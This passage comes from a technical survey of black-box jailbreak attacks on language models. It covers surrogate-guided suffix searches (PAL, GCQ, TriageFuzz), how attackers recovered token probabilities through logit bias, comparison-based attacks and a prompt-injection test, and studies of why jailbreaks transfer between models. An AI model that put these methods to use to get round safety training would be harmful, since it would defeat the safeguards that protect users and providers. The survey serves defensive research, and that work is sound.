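Suppose that under G a refusal opening has a probability of 0.50 and the goal token has 0.45. PAL drops G after one token and continues from F, which matches two tokens but fails badly at the third, even though one small improvement to G would have produced the entire string. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss the best candidate, but argue that the queries it saves far outweigh this drawback.

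GCQ's early stopping never makes this mistake, but it saves less as a result. A logprob cannot be positive, so further tokens cannot lower the loss, and a prompt that GCQ abandons would not have entered the buffer anyway.

Prefix ranking also relies on the goal string describing a successful answer well, and often it doesn't. Of PAL's 37 successful jailbreaks of one GPT-3.5-Turbo version, only 6 repeated the goal string exactly. Some answers skipped the agreeable opening and began with the harmful content. PAL generates a longer answer only for the winning candidate at each step, so it misses any losing candidate that would have produced such an answer.

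### How OpenAI narrowed its interface

Hayase and colleagues report that OpenAI restricted the relevant features twice. Around September 2023, it stopped returning logprobs for prompt tokens, which removed the direct way to score a goal string. Attackers could still score one by combining logit bias with top-five logprobs, but at a higher cost. GCQ had to make a separate request for each goal token, because a bias applied to the whole answer and the bias that suited one position could fail at the next. The cost of scoring a goal string therefore rose faster than its length.

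In March 2024, OpenAI changed the interface so that logit bias no longer affected which tokens appeared in the list of logprobs. Hayase and colleagues describe their technique as obsolete for OpenAI's models after that change. PAL's two-query method depended on the same behaviour, so it would have stopped working too.

Even then, as of May 2024, an attacker could try one bias after another until the model output the goal token, and infer the token's probability from the size of the bias required. Hayase and colleagues expected this search to make the attack significantly more expensive. Each restriction left attackers another way to get scores, but a more expensive one, which matters a great deal for an attack that needs thousands of them.

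The episode also shows why it is hard to judge an interface one feature at a time. A list of five tokens gives little information about an unlikely goal token, and a logit bias returns no probabilities, but together they revealed the probability of any token the attacker chose. The March 2024 change kept both features but prevented attackers from combining them this way, which disrupted ordinary developers less than removing either would have. Sitawarin and colleagues had considered full removal, but objected that it would make the service much less useful and would not affect attacks that use only the output text.

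### What providers return in 2026

OpenAI's reference page for developers, *Create chat completion*, still lists logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, as well as logit bias. According to the page, support varies by model, particularly among newer *reasoning models*, which generate intermediate working before they answer.

In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" but reports still getting some logprobs from GPT-5.1. OpenAI states that two of its newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, cannot run with reasoning switched off. If that error applies to them, they return no logprobs under any setting, though this inference rests on a forum post, not a documented rule.

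Anthropic lets developers send requests to its Claude models in OpenAI's format, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* marks the fields for logprobs and logit bias as "Ignored". Anthropic's own interface offered neither in early 2024.

Google's support for logprobs has varied over time and between models. Its Gemini interface returned none in early 2024. A user in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* later found them on a Gemini 1.5 model, but hit a daily limit after three requests. By July 2025, Google was promoting the feature to developers in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a tutorial that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 2026, a user reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those newer models returned none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These are users' observations, and Google may have had reasons unrelated to security for the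 changes.

Patchy evidence suggests that an attacker is more likely to get logprobs from an older model than from a new one. This also limits how far the PAL and GCQ results apply to current services. The shutdown dates OpenAI announced for both GPT-3.5-Turbo versions that PAL attacked have passed, so nobody can repeat those experiments on the same targets.

### Noise in the target's answers

Even when an interface returns logprobs, the same prompt doesn't always get the same numbers. Hayase and colleagues sent one prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo 1,000 times, with a fixed goal string of eight tokens, and found that the loss varied with a standard deviation of 0.068. They saw variation even when they fixed the *seed*, the number that is supposed to make a model's random choices repeatable, and did not know the cause. As of 2026, OpenAI lists the seed setting as deprecated and notes that "Determinism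 is not guaranteed".

The noise is small compared with the differences in loss the search usually has to detect. The best and worst prompts in GCQ's buffer typically differed by at least 3, about 44 times the standard deviation of the noise. Hayase and colleagues therefore scored each prompt once and did not correct for noise.

Comparisons are less reliable when the losses are close. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, two prompts whose true losses differ by 0.3 will be ranked in the wrong order about once in a thousand times, and two whose losses differ by 0.05 about 30% of the time. Choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal prompts does little harm at any one step, but it could slow a search that has stalled, because the candidates' losses are then all close together.

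Randomness also causes a problem for PAL, because its two-query method assumes that the model's scores stay the same between queries, apart from the bias. Sitawarin and colleagues added checks for this, found between 1 and 10 violations in a typical attack run, and judged the effect on their results insignificant. They also required the goal token to lead the next-highest token by a wider margin on OpenAI's models than on others, because they had noticed that answers were more repeatable when the lead was large.

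A prompt can also succeed once and then fail. When Hayase and colleagues tried each of GCQ's solutions one more time, 519 of them, about 90%, produced the goal string again. Some loss is expected because a search that stops at its first success will sometimes stop on a prompt that worked by chance. Repeating each prompt once gives a fair estimate of the average success rate, but it can't show whether most prompts work nine times in ten or a minority hardly ever work again.

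### Feedback from text alone

Sitawarin and colleagues say PAL's main limitation is that some interfaces don't offer logprobs or logit bias. PAL uses a loss to choose the best candidate, and text alone doesn't directly provide that loss. They suggest replacing it with a score computed from the answer, such as a judge model's rating of how fully the answer complies.

Several attacks that use readable prompts already work this way. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), for example, one language model rewrites the request and another scores the results. Sitawarin and colleagues estimated that a full TAP run against GPT-3.5-Turbo took 92 queries and cost $5.34 at January 2024 prices, including $4.21 for GPT-4 as the judge. A full PAL run made 25,000 queries and cost $3.60. At that price per score, a judge is better suited to an attack that makes a few substantial changes to a prompt than to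 one that tests thousands of small changes.

A judge also can't rank suffixes when the target gives the same answer to each. If 32 slightly different suffixes all produce an identical stock refusal, they get the same score, even if one of them made the goal string a hundred times more likely.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, tried to get the missing information by asking the target for it in ordinary language. Asking for a number didn't work. They made small changes to a picture and had Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model, rate its confidence about the contents from 1 to 100. The answers were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, while the model's underlying scores, which the researchers could inspect, changed gradually.

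Asking the model to compare two inputs worked much better. It sometimes chose the worse picture, but only when the two were close. More often it rejected a real improvement, which slows a search without sending it the wrong way. An attack can make a random change, ask the target which version is closer to the goal, and keep the change if the target picks the new version. The search requires no logprobs, surrogate or judge.

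On 50 harmful requests, with at most 200 queries each, the method succeeded at these rates.

| Target | Before the search | Search with logprobs | Search with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% |

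The paper's text reports a success rate of at least 98% for all models, but the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 40%. The high rates are partly due to the searches starting from suffix templates that earlier researchers had tailored to each model. Successful attacks on GPT-4.1 mini needed only about five queries on average, too few for many successive improvements. These results therefore show that comparisons can complete an attack that starts from a good template, but they are weaker evidence that comparisons can build one from scratch.

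A test on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model is processing, compares the two methods more evenly. Across 56 cases, attacks using comparisons succeeded 87.5% of the time against GPT-4o mini, and attacks using logprobs succeeded 85.7% of the time. Against GPT-4o, the rates were 75.0% and 76.8%. Each gap is a single case. Against Claude Sonnet 3.7, which doesn't offer logprobs, using comparisons raised the success rate from 26.8% to 62.5%.

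However, the attack needs a target that compares inputs reliably. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare jailbreak prompts, which left the attack with no signal, and the smallest Qwen model picked whichever input came first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare better. The Qwen family fits that pattern on images, with attack success rising from 5% on the smallest model to 47% on the largest. Claude Sonnet 4 is an exception, since it resisted jailbreaks far better than Sonnet 3.5.

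An attacker can also combine text-only feedback with a surrogate. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Claude Opus 4 with altered images, comparisons alone succeeded 26% of the time and images transferred from local models succeeded 32% of the time. Starting the comparison search from the transferred images raised success to 65%. They did not test this combination on jailbreak suffixes, which would be harder because the candidates on a surrogate's shortlist often differ by one token, and the target's comparisons are least reliable when two inputs are nearly equal.

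## How much the surrogate adds

A direct test of what a surrogate adds would run the same attack with and without it and keep everything else the same. Neither the PAL paper nor the GCQ paper includes exactly this test, but some of their comparisons are close enough for a rough estimate. These comparisons date from early 2024, and the commercial models attacked are now obsolete.

### PAL on 50 requests

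Sitawarin and colleagues tested PAL on 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They used Vicuna-7B as the surrogate and allowed up to 25,000 queries per request. The targets were two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo (0613 and 1106) and the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which they queried as if through OpenAI's API.

Two of the researchers read the longer answer that the target gave to the best candidate at each step. They counted an attack as successful if at least one answer was clearly harmful and could help someone carry out the request. They counted mere agreement to help as a failure, along with some answers that were presented as dangerous instructions but contained only a food recipe. They also recorded how often the target output the goal string word for word.

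The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer and, in brackets, the share that produced the exact goal string. The PAL figures come from runs in which the surrogate was not retrained.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 4% (0%) | 80% (4%) | 58% (8%) |
| RAL | 26% (10%) | not tested | not tested |
| PAL | 48% (38%) | 78% (28%) | 70% (16%) |

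TAP, which uses language models to drive the attack, was the strongest earlier query-only attack the PAL researchers knew of. PAL clearly beat it only on Llama-2-7B, where PAL succeeded on 24 requests and TAP on 2. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, PAL succeeded on 39 and TAP on 40. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, the counts were 35 and 29, a gap that chance could easily produce with 50 requests.

The first two TAP figures come from TAP's developers, who labelled only the answer that a judge model had rated highest for each request. Sitawarin and colleagues read every answer, which gave PAL more chances to count as successful, and they acknowledge that their rates may be slightly higher as a result. They ran TAP themselves on the 1106 version and scored it the same way as PAL.

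Even the successful attacks produced fairly mild answers. Sitawarin and colleagues judged that these answers posed no immediate threat, because the instructions were too vague for a non-expert to follow and less useful than an internet search. They could not tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or were toning down their answers.

The targets also rank differently on the two measures. PAL got the exact goal string from Llama-2-7B more often than from either GPT-3.5-Turbo version, but it got harmful content from Llama-2-7B less often.

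### Random search as a control

RAL is a better guide to the surrogate's contribution than TAP, because RAL is PAL without the surrogate. RAL and PAL both send the target 32 candidates per step, use the same loss and have the same limit of 25,000 queries. On Llama-2-7B, RAL succeeded on 13 of 50 requests and PAL on 24, a difference of 22 percentage points. If the two results were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 40 points. Comparing the attacks request by request would probably narrow it, since both faced the same 50 requests. The gap was wider on exact goal strings, with RAL succeeding on 5 requests and PAL on 19.

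If RAL's search did not start from the same surrogate-made suffix as PAL's, part of PAL's lead could come from that suffix rather than from anything the surrogate does afterwards. Sitawarin and colleagues never explicitly state RAL's starting suffix. They list only the gradient and filtering steps as removed, which taken literally would mean that RAL kept the surrogate-made suffix. But they also write that RAL needs no local model, and in an appendix they give 20 exclamation marks as their default starting suffix.

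RAL therefore most likely started from exclamation marks. If so, the 22-point difference combines the effects of PAL's better starting suffix, the surrogate's gradients and its filter. Starting RAL from PAL's suffix would separate the effect of the suffix from the other two. If RAL then matched PAL, an attacker could use the surrogate once, to produce the starting suffix, and search at random from there. Sitawarin and colleagues do not report such a run.

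They also ran RAL only on Llama-2-7B, skipping some combinations to limit costs. That leaves no control for PAL's 78% and 70% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the surrogate's contribution to those results is unknown. It may well be smaller than on Llama-2-7B, because random search has a better chance against a target that is easier to jailbreak.

### What gradients contribute

In the white-box test by Sitawarin and colleagues, removing the gradients cut the success rate of GCG++ from 94% to 78%. This isolates the effect of gradients, which is one part of what a surrogate adds. These rates count exact goal strings, not harmful answers. The same paper elsewhere reports a rate of 88% for GCG++ after the same 1,000 steps, so the gradients may have added 10 points instead of 16.

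This result is hard to apply to PAL. The white-box search tested 512 candidates per step, or about 512,000 over the run, roughly 20 times PAL's query limit. Gradients might matter more under PAL's lower limit, which leaves fewer attempts to make up for poor proposals. On the other hand, the test removed the target's own gradient, which is presumably more accurate than a surrogate's.

Hayase and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. On Vicuna 7B, GCG needed roughly half as many loss evaluations to reach the same success rate when each step focused on one promising position in the suffix. Their surrogate-free attack searches the same way but without gradients, and it still outperformed the original GCG by about 30%. The better search procedure therefore more than made up for losing even the target's own gradient. The surrogate-free attack also got harmful text past OpenAI's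 moderation classifier nearly every time.

In experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues, a detail unrelated to gradients had a larger effect. Adjusting the goal string to match how Llama-2 formats the start of its answers raised the success rate of ordinary GCG from 56% to 76% after 1,000 steps. On Vicuna-7B, which starts its answers differently, the same adjustment cut the success rate of one version of GCG++ from 90% to 22%. PAL and RAL both use this adjustment, so it can't explain the gap between them. But it could easily distort comparisons between attacks from different papers, where a formatting choice might matter more than the presence of a surrogate.

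The adjusted goal string, the new loss and smaller changes to the code account for most of the difference between GCG and GCG++. After 500 steps, GCG++ succeeded on 80% of requests against Llama-2-7B (56% for GCG), 96% against Vicuna-7B (86% for GCG) and 80% against OpenChat-3.5, another open-weight model (70% for GCG). On Llama-2-7B, GCG++ reached a 50% success rate in about 100 steps, while GCG took about 400.

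### Exact goal strings

GCQ's designers tested it on 574 harmful strings from Zou and colleagues, which the target had to output exactly. The table shows the results with different versions of Vicuna 1.3.

| Attack | Surrogate | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure transfer | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | 0% |
| GCQ | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | 38.8% |
| GCQ | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 7B | 79.1% |

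In the last row, the surrogate and the target are the same model, so the guidance is as accurate as it can be. A related model of a different size was about half as effective. Pure transfer from Vicuna 7B also scored 0% on Vicuna 13B, the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B, and Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

This comparison shows how much an attacker gains by adding queries to an attack that already uses a surrogate. Measuring what the surrogate itself adds would require a control like RAL. The closest thing to that control is a test of AutoDAN, an earlier attack that evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm and uses no surrogate. AutoDAN produced one of the 574 strings in one mode and none in another. But its default settings gave it only about a quarter as much searching as GCQ, and it was designed to elicit compliance, not exact strings.

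Hayase and colleagues also tested how well guidance carries over between the three sizes of Vicuna, taking gradients from one size and losses from another. Gradients from the 13-billion-parameter model worked almost as well on the 33-billion model as that model's own. Gradients from the 7-billion model worked poorly on both larger models, and those from the 13-billion model worked poorly on the 7-billion one. They concluded that the two larger models resemble each other more than either resembles the smallest. GCQ's 38.8% therefore comes from one of the less favourable pairs, and a better-matched surrogate might have done more. These tests also allowed nearly 400 times as many queries as GCQ had against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

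The GPT-3.5 Turbo results look stronger. The target was a text-completion version, which continues a passage instead of holding a conversation. Hayase and colleagues allowed up to $1 per string and spent $80 on all 574 strings. GCQ produced 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each, and 86.0% for at most 20 cents each.

These totals include the 161 strings that the repetitive starting prompt produced before any search. GCQ found about 81% of the remaining 413 within a budget of 20 cents, but the starting prompt probably helped with these too. Only 2 of the 20 attempts that began from random tokens succeeded, even though the surrogate was still filtering candidates, so its filter was rarely enough by itself within that budget.

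GCQ's success rate also depended on the length of the goal string. With 20-token prompts, it was 97.9% for goal strings of up to 20 tokens but fell steeply for longer ones. A longer string doesn't fit into the starting prompt even once, and the search may also have too few tokens to change. Hayase and colleagues retried the 39 longer strings that had failed, using 40-token prompts and a limit of $2 each. All 39 succeeded, at an average cost of 41 cents.

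They do not report a run on GPT-3.5 Turbo that kept the repetitive starting prompt but chose candidates at random, so we can't tell how much the starting prompt, the queries and the surrogate each contributed to the success rates.

### Counting the cost

Researchers usually measure the efficiency of a query attack by counting its queries. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that monetary cost is a better measure for language models, because services charge by the token and many attacks also need other models. On successful runs against the same targets, PAL made roughly 70 to 160 times as many queries as TAP but cost less than half as much, because its queries are short and TAP's cost also includes a judge.

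Their cost figures cover only successful attacks. An attacker also pays for failed attacks, which are expensive because they run to their limit. Of the $3.60 for a full PAL run, $1.45 went to the target's provider and $2.15 to renting a processor for the surrogate. If a full RAL run costs only the $1.45 and a full TAP run costs $5.34, counting the failures changes the averages as follows.

| Target | Attack | Cost per success, successful runs only | Cost per success, failed runs included |
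|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TAP | $3.85 | $132.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | RAL | $0.60 | $4.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | PAL | $1.54 | $5.44 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | TAP | $1.34 | $2.68 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | PAL | $0.24 | $1.26 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | TAP | $1.68 | $5.55 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | PAL | $0.53 | $2.07 |

Counting the cost of failed attacks, PAL is still cheaper than TAP on all three targets, but it is slightly more expensive per success than RAL on Llama-2-7B. There, the surrogate nearly doubled the number of requests on which the attack worked, but at these prices it also a little more than doubled total spending.

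The comparison of 26% with 48% gave RAL and PAL the same number of queries, but if money is the right measure, they should have had the same budget. With $3.60 to spend on each request, RAL could have made about 62,000 queries instead of 25,000. Sitawarin and colleagues do not report how many more requests would have succeeded with the extra queries, so PAL's lead at equal cost is unknown, though probably smaller than 22 points.

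How much the surrogate adds to the cost depends heavily on the target's price. At ten times the target's actual price, a full RAL run would have cost $14.50 and a full PAL run $16.65, so the surrogate would have added only about 15%.

A provider that watches for abuse may also slow down or suspend an account after repeated failed jailbreaks, and 25,000 near-identical queries are much easier to notice than TAP's 92. For an attacker worried about this, avoiding these penalties could be a much stronger reason to save queries than the service charge.

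### Better results without a surrogate

Soon after PAL and GCQ, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reported higher success rates without a surrogate. The researchers wrote a prompt template by hand, sometimes adapting it to the target, and placed the request inside it. They then used random search to change a suffix and raise the logprob of a single agreeable opening word in the target's response.

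On Llama-2-7B, the template alone never succeeded, and adding random search raised the success rate to about 50%. Starting the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request to the same model, a technique called self-transfer, raised the rate to 100%. On GPT-3.5, the template alone succeeded every time. The attacks also reached 100% on GPT-4o and on R2D2, an open-weight model trained specifically to resist GCG.

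These rates are not directly comparable with PAL's because Andriushchenko and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge success, while Sitawarin and colleagues had people read the answers. The 50% for template and random search is only roughly level with PAL's 48%. The attacks also use queries differently, because scoring one opening word usually takes far fewer queries than scoring PAL's longer goal string.

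Still, the increase from 50% to 100% shows how much the starting suffix can matter on Llama-2-7B, since the search method and the target stayed the same. This makes it more plausible that a good part of PAL's lead over RAL came from its starting suffix. It also suggests that a suffix that has already worked on the target would be a better starting point, because it carries information about the target, while PAL's first suffix reflects only the surrogate.

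The surrogate still has one advantage over this method, which is automation. PAL builds its prompts from a request and a goal string, while someone has to write the template and adapt it to resistant models. Success rates don't measure that work. But for an attacker with a good template, the evidence from 2024 gives little reason to add a surrogate.

### A surrogate under a tight query limit

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) introduced a more recent attack, TriageFuzz, in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* and tested it under much tighter query limits, some as low as 10 queries. The name comes from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. TriageFuzz needs only text from the target, but it uses a local copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a surrogate to score the tokens of each prompt.

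The scores estimate how much each token contributes to a refusal. They come from the surrogate's *attention weights*, numbers that determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. A second local model, Vicuna-13B, then rewrites only the parts of the prompt with high scores. If the target refuses every new version, a small classifier uses the surrogate's internal state on each version to estimate how strongly that version triggers refusal. The attack bases more of its next rewrites on the versions with lower estimates. For example, if three failed versions have estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, one setting of the allocation formula divides ten rewrites among them as 1, 2 and 7.

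This use of the surrogate differs from PAL's. Even when the target's refusals are all alike, the surrogate estimates which prompt came closest to succeeding, without further queries to the target.

The table shows success rates after 25 queries on requests from HarmBench, a standard set of malicious prompts. PAIR, a predecessor of TAP, uses a language model to repeatedly revise one prompt in response to the target's answers.

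| Target | PAIR | TAP | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5% | 48.5% | 88.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74.0% | 58.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 52.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.0% | 24.5% | 80.5% |

On Gemma-7B, an open-weight model from Google, TriageFuzz reached a 90% success rate after 18 queries, while the best of the other attacks needed 62. Chen and colleagues also tested GCG, whose success rate was between 0% and 3% after 25 queries. This is weak evidence about GCG's effectiveness, because GCG normally uses 512 evaluations to test the candidates for one step.

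The commercial models in these tests were already old by 2026, and an automated judge decided what counted as harmful. The judge's errors would affect the absolute rates more than the ranking, as Chen and colleagues point out, unless it was biased towards one attack's style of prompt. The query limit counts only requests to the target. The researchers acknowledge that running a surrogate takes extra computing power, but they consider this justified when the aim is to find a model's weaknesses.

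PAIR and TAP differ from TriageFuzz in more than the surrogate, so the gaps in the table are larger than the surrogate's own contribution. A closer control is a variant of TriageFuzz that chooses at random which parts of the prompt to rewrite. Chen and colleagues compared the two on three targets, with limits from 10 to 25 queries, and the full method did better on all three. This is good evidence that the token scores help. However, they describe the variant as dropping only the token scores, so it presumably kept the classifier that ranks failed prompts, which also depends on the surrogate. The surrogate's full contribution could be larger than this test shows.

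They also replaced the surrogate with Qwen2-7B-Instruct and with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The success rate after 25 queries typically changed by only 2 to 4 percentage points. All three surrogates are instruction-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the test can't show how well the attack would work with a base model like the one GCQ used.

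## Why one model can predict another's weaknesses

Replacing TriageFuzz's surrogate with a model from another developer barely changed its success rate. Models that different companies trained separately must therefore share something that an attack can use. Researchers disagree about what that is, partly because they have measured different kinds of similarity.

### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

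Two models may have *shared weaknesses*, meaning that a prompt that jailbreaks one also jailbreaks the other. They may have *shared rankings*, meaning that their losses put candidate prompts in roughly the same order. Or they may have *shared representations*, meaning that prompts with similar *activations* in one model also have similar activations in the other. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer.

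| Assumption | How to test it | Attacks that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weaknesses | Send the same finished prompts to both models | Pure transfer; MAJIC, in a looser form |
| Shared rankings | Score the same candidates on both models | PAL and GCQ |
| Shared representations | Compare the two models' activations | None directly, though TriageFuzz comes close |

Pure transfer needs a finished prompt that works on both models, even if their losses disagree about every other prompt the search tried. PAL and GCQ need only the surrogate to rank candidates better than chance. MAJIC needs strategies that work on the surrogate to work more often than average on the target, even if individual prompts don't transfer. TriageFuzz needs the surrogate's refusal estimates to predict the target's refusals, but the two models can compute refusals differently.

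Two models' losses can rank single-token changes to a prompt similarly even if the models don't share weaknesses, which is how GCQ could succeed between two Vicuna models where pure transfer always failed. Conversely, a well-written fictional setting might jailbreak both models even if their losses rank single-token changes to it differently.

Models can also share weaknesses and rankings without sharing representations. Suppose one model stores two numbers for each prompt, a and b, and outputs their sum. Another model stores 100a and b, and divides the first number by 100 before adding them. Both models give the same output for every prompt, but prompts whose stored numbers are close together in the first model can be far apart in the second, where differences in a are 100 times larger. An attacker who could add 1 to the first stored number would raise the output by 1 in the first model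 but by only 0.01 in the second.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a simple pair of networks, then tests it on real models. Attacks that altered a language model's internal representations jailbroke that model but failed on others. Among models that take both images and text, such attacks could transfer when the models' internal geometries were similar enough. Text prompts don't face this obstacle because every language model accepts text, even if models process it differently. So the transfer of a text jailbreak doesn't by itself show that two models represent prompts similarly.

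### Comparing 20 models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, argue that shared representations explain shared weaknesses in practice. They tested 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They paired each model as the source with every other model as the target, for a total of 380 pairs.

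They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts. They then sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model, about two million in all, and scored them with an automated judge. Nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score across its ten responses. With only one response per prompt, many of these prompts would have looked like clear successes or failures by luck.

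The comparison used strategies from an existing collection without tuning them to any of the 20 models, so "source" and "target" are only labels. The experiment measures how far the same prompts jailbreak both models, not whether an attack optimised on one still works on the other.

To measure how similarly two models represent prompts, Angell and colleagues gave both the same harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations at the last token, at one layer part of the way through the network. For each model they then drew a graph that links every prompt to its nearest neighbours, the prompts with the most similar activations. If A and B are the sets of links in the two graphs, the similarity is

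S = (links in both A and B) / (links in A, B or both)

Suppose two graphs have 100 links each and share 40 of them. Together they contain 160 different links, 40 shared and 60 unique to each graph, so their similarity is 40/160 = 0.25. Two unrelated graphs would score far lower, about 0.005 with 1,000 prompts and ten neighbours each. Pairs of models in the study rarely scored above 0.5, which would require two graphs of 100 links to share about 67.

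The measure uses only which prompts are neighbours, so it can compare models that have different numbers of dimensions or split text into different tokens. But it needs both models' activations, so an attacker can't compute it for a target they can only query.

In this sample, attacks never transferred poorly between highly similar models, but they also transferred well between some dissimilar ones. An attacker who knew the similarity scores could therefore choose a very similar surrogate with some confidence, but would have no good reason to reject a dissimilar one without testing it.

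A prompt's strength on the source model also predicted whether it worked on the target. Angell and colleagues measured this with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random prompt that worked on the target had a higher score on the source than a random prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every prompt that worked scored higher than every prompt that failed.

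A high AUROC doesn't mean that many prompts transfer. If only 10 of 1,000 prompts work on the target, and those 10 are the strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 but the success rate is 1%. The ranking is still valuable, because an attacker who sent only the 10 strongest prompts would succeed every time. However, AUROC can't be compared with the attack success rates that other papers report. Filtering with a surrogate also depends on ranking, but the AUROC here measures how well finished prompts that differ greatly from each other are ranked, while PAL and GCQ have to rank candidates that differ by one token.

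### What the correlation can't settle

In a talk on the study, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer and might be a proxy for the real cause. Model family is an obvious candidate. Models from the same family were more similar than models from different families, and often they share training data or one was trained on another's outputs. They may well share safety training too. Any of these could give two models similar representations and similar weaknesses without the representations causing the weaknesses. To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues made some models more similar by distillation and found that transfer rose.

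There is also less evidence than the count of 380 pairs suggests. The pairs are 190 combinations of two models counted in both directions, and each model appears in 19 combinations, so one unusually weak or resistant model can shift a tenth of the points together. Angell said the correlation became tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, in line with a theory that larger models converge on similar representations. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Six models make 15 combinations, too few to support a claim about how the relationship changes with size.

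A listener at the talk objected to the use of harmless prompts. A model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless prompts almost identically, but the earlier version would answer harmful requests that the later one refuses. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for comparison, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but he accepted that it doesn't answer the counterexample, which shows that similarity on harmless prompts doesn't guarantee that two models refuse the same requests.

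The counterexample also shows why the direction of transfer matters. A jailbreak that works on the version with refusal training will probably work on the version without it, because that version refuses few requests. But a prompt that works on the version without refusal training may be just the plain request, which the trained version refuses. The similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't account for this difference. The measure of transfer that Angell plotted against it in the talk was also symmetric.

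Three other things limit how far the result extends. Each similarity score comes from one layer. The researchers tried layers at different depths, but a model's behaviour depends on all of its layers. All 20 models have open weights, so the study can't show whether the relationship holds for commercial models, which may be trained differently and often have separate filters. The 20 models are also all text-only and share the same general design.

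The study also found that prompts assigning the model a persona transferred far more often than prompts disguising the request with a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. But a cipher can also fail because the target can't decode it. In the talk, Angell gave the example of a request with its vowels removed, which a model partly misunderstood and answered with harmless general information. A smaller model may be unable to decode a prompt that a larger one can, in which case the attack would fail to transfer because the models differ in ability. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require checking whether each model could decode the prompt.

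### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Only a few of the 33 strategies involved optimised suffixes, which are what PAL produces. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied these suffixes in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models, they used GCG to optimise 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

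An automated judge labeled which combinations succeeded. A research assistant checked 2,000 of these labels and agreed with 98.65% of them. This makes the labels more trustworthy than those in studies that only look for refusal phrases.

Their predictors rely on a *refusal direction*. Earlier researchers had found that one can average a model's activations over harmful requests, subtract the average over harmless ones, and get a direction that controls refusal. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues measured three quantities along or around this direction:

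- *Refusal connectivity* is how far the request's activations point in the refusal direction before the attacker adds a suffix.
- *Suffix push* is how much the suffix reduces that amount.
- *Orthogonal shift* is how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and the refusal direction is the unit vector along the first axis. A request's activation starts at (5, 1), and adding a suffix moves it to (2, 5). The request's refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 3 (from 5 to 2) and the orthogonal shift is 4 (from 1 to 5).

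Ball and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts success from all three quantities, while allowing for some requests being easier to jailbreak and some suffixes being stronger for other reasons. The first four columns of numbers below cover transfer between requests on the same model, and the last covers suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
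|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the predictors | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% |

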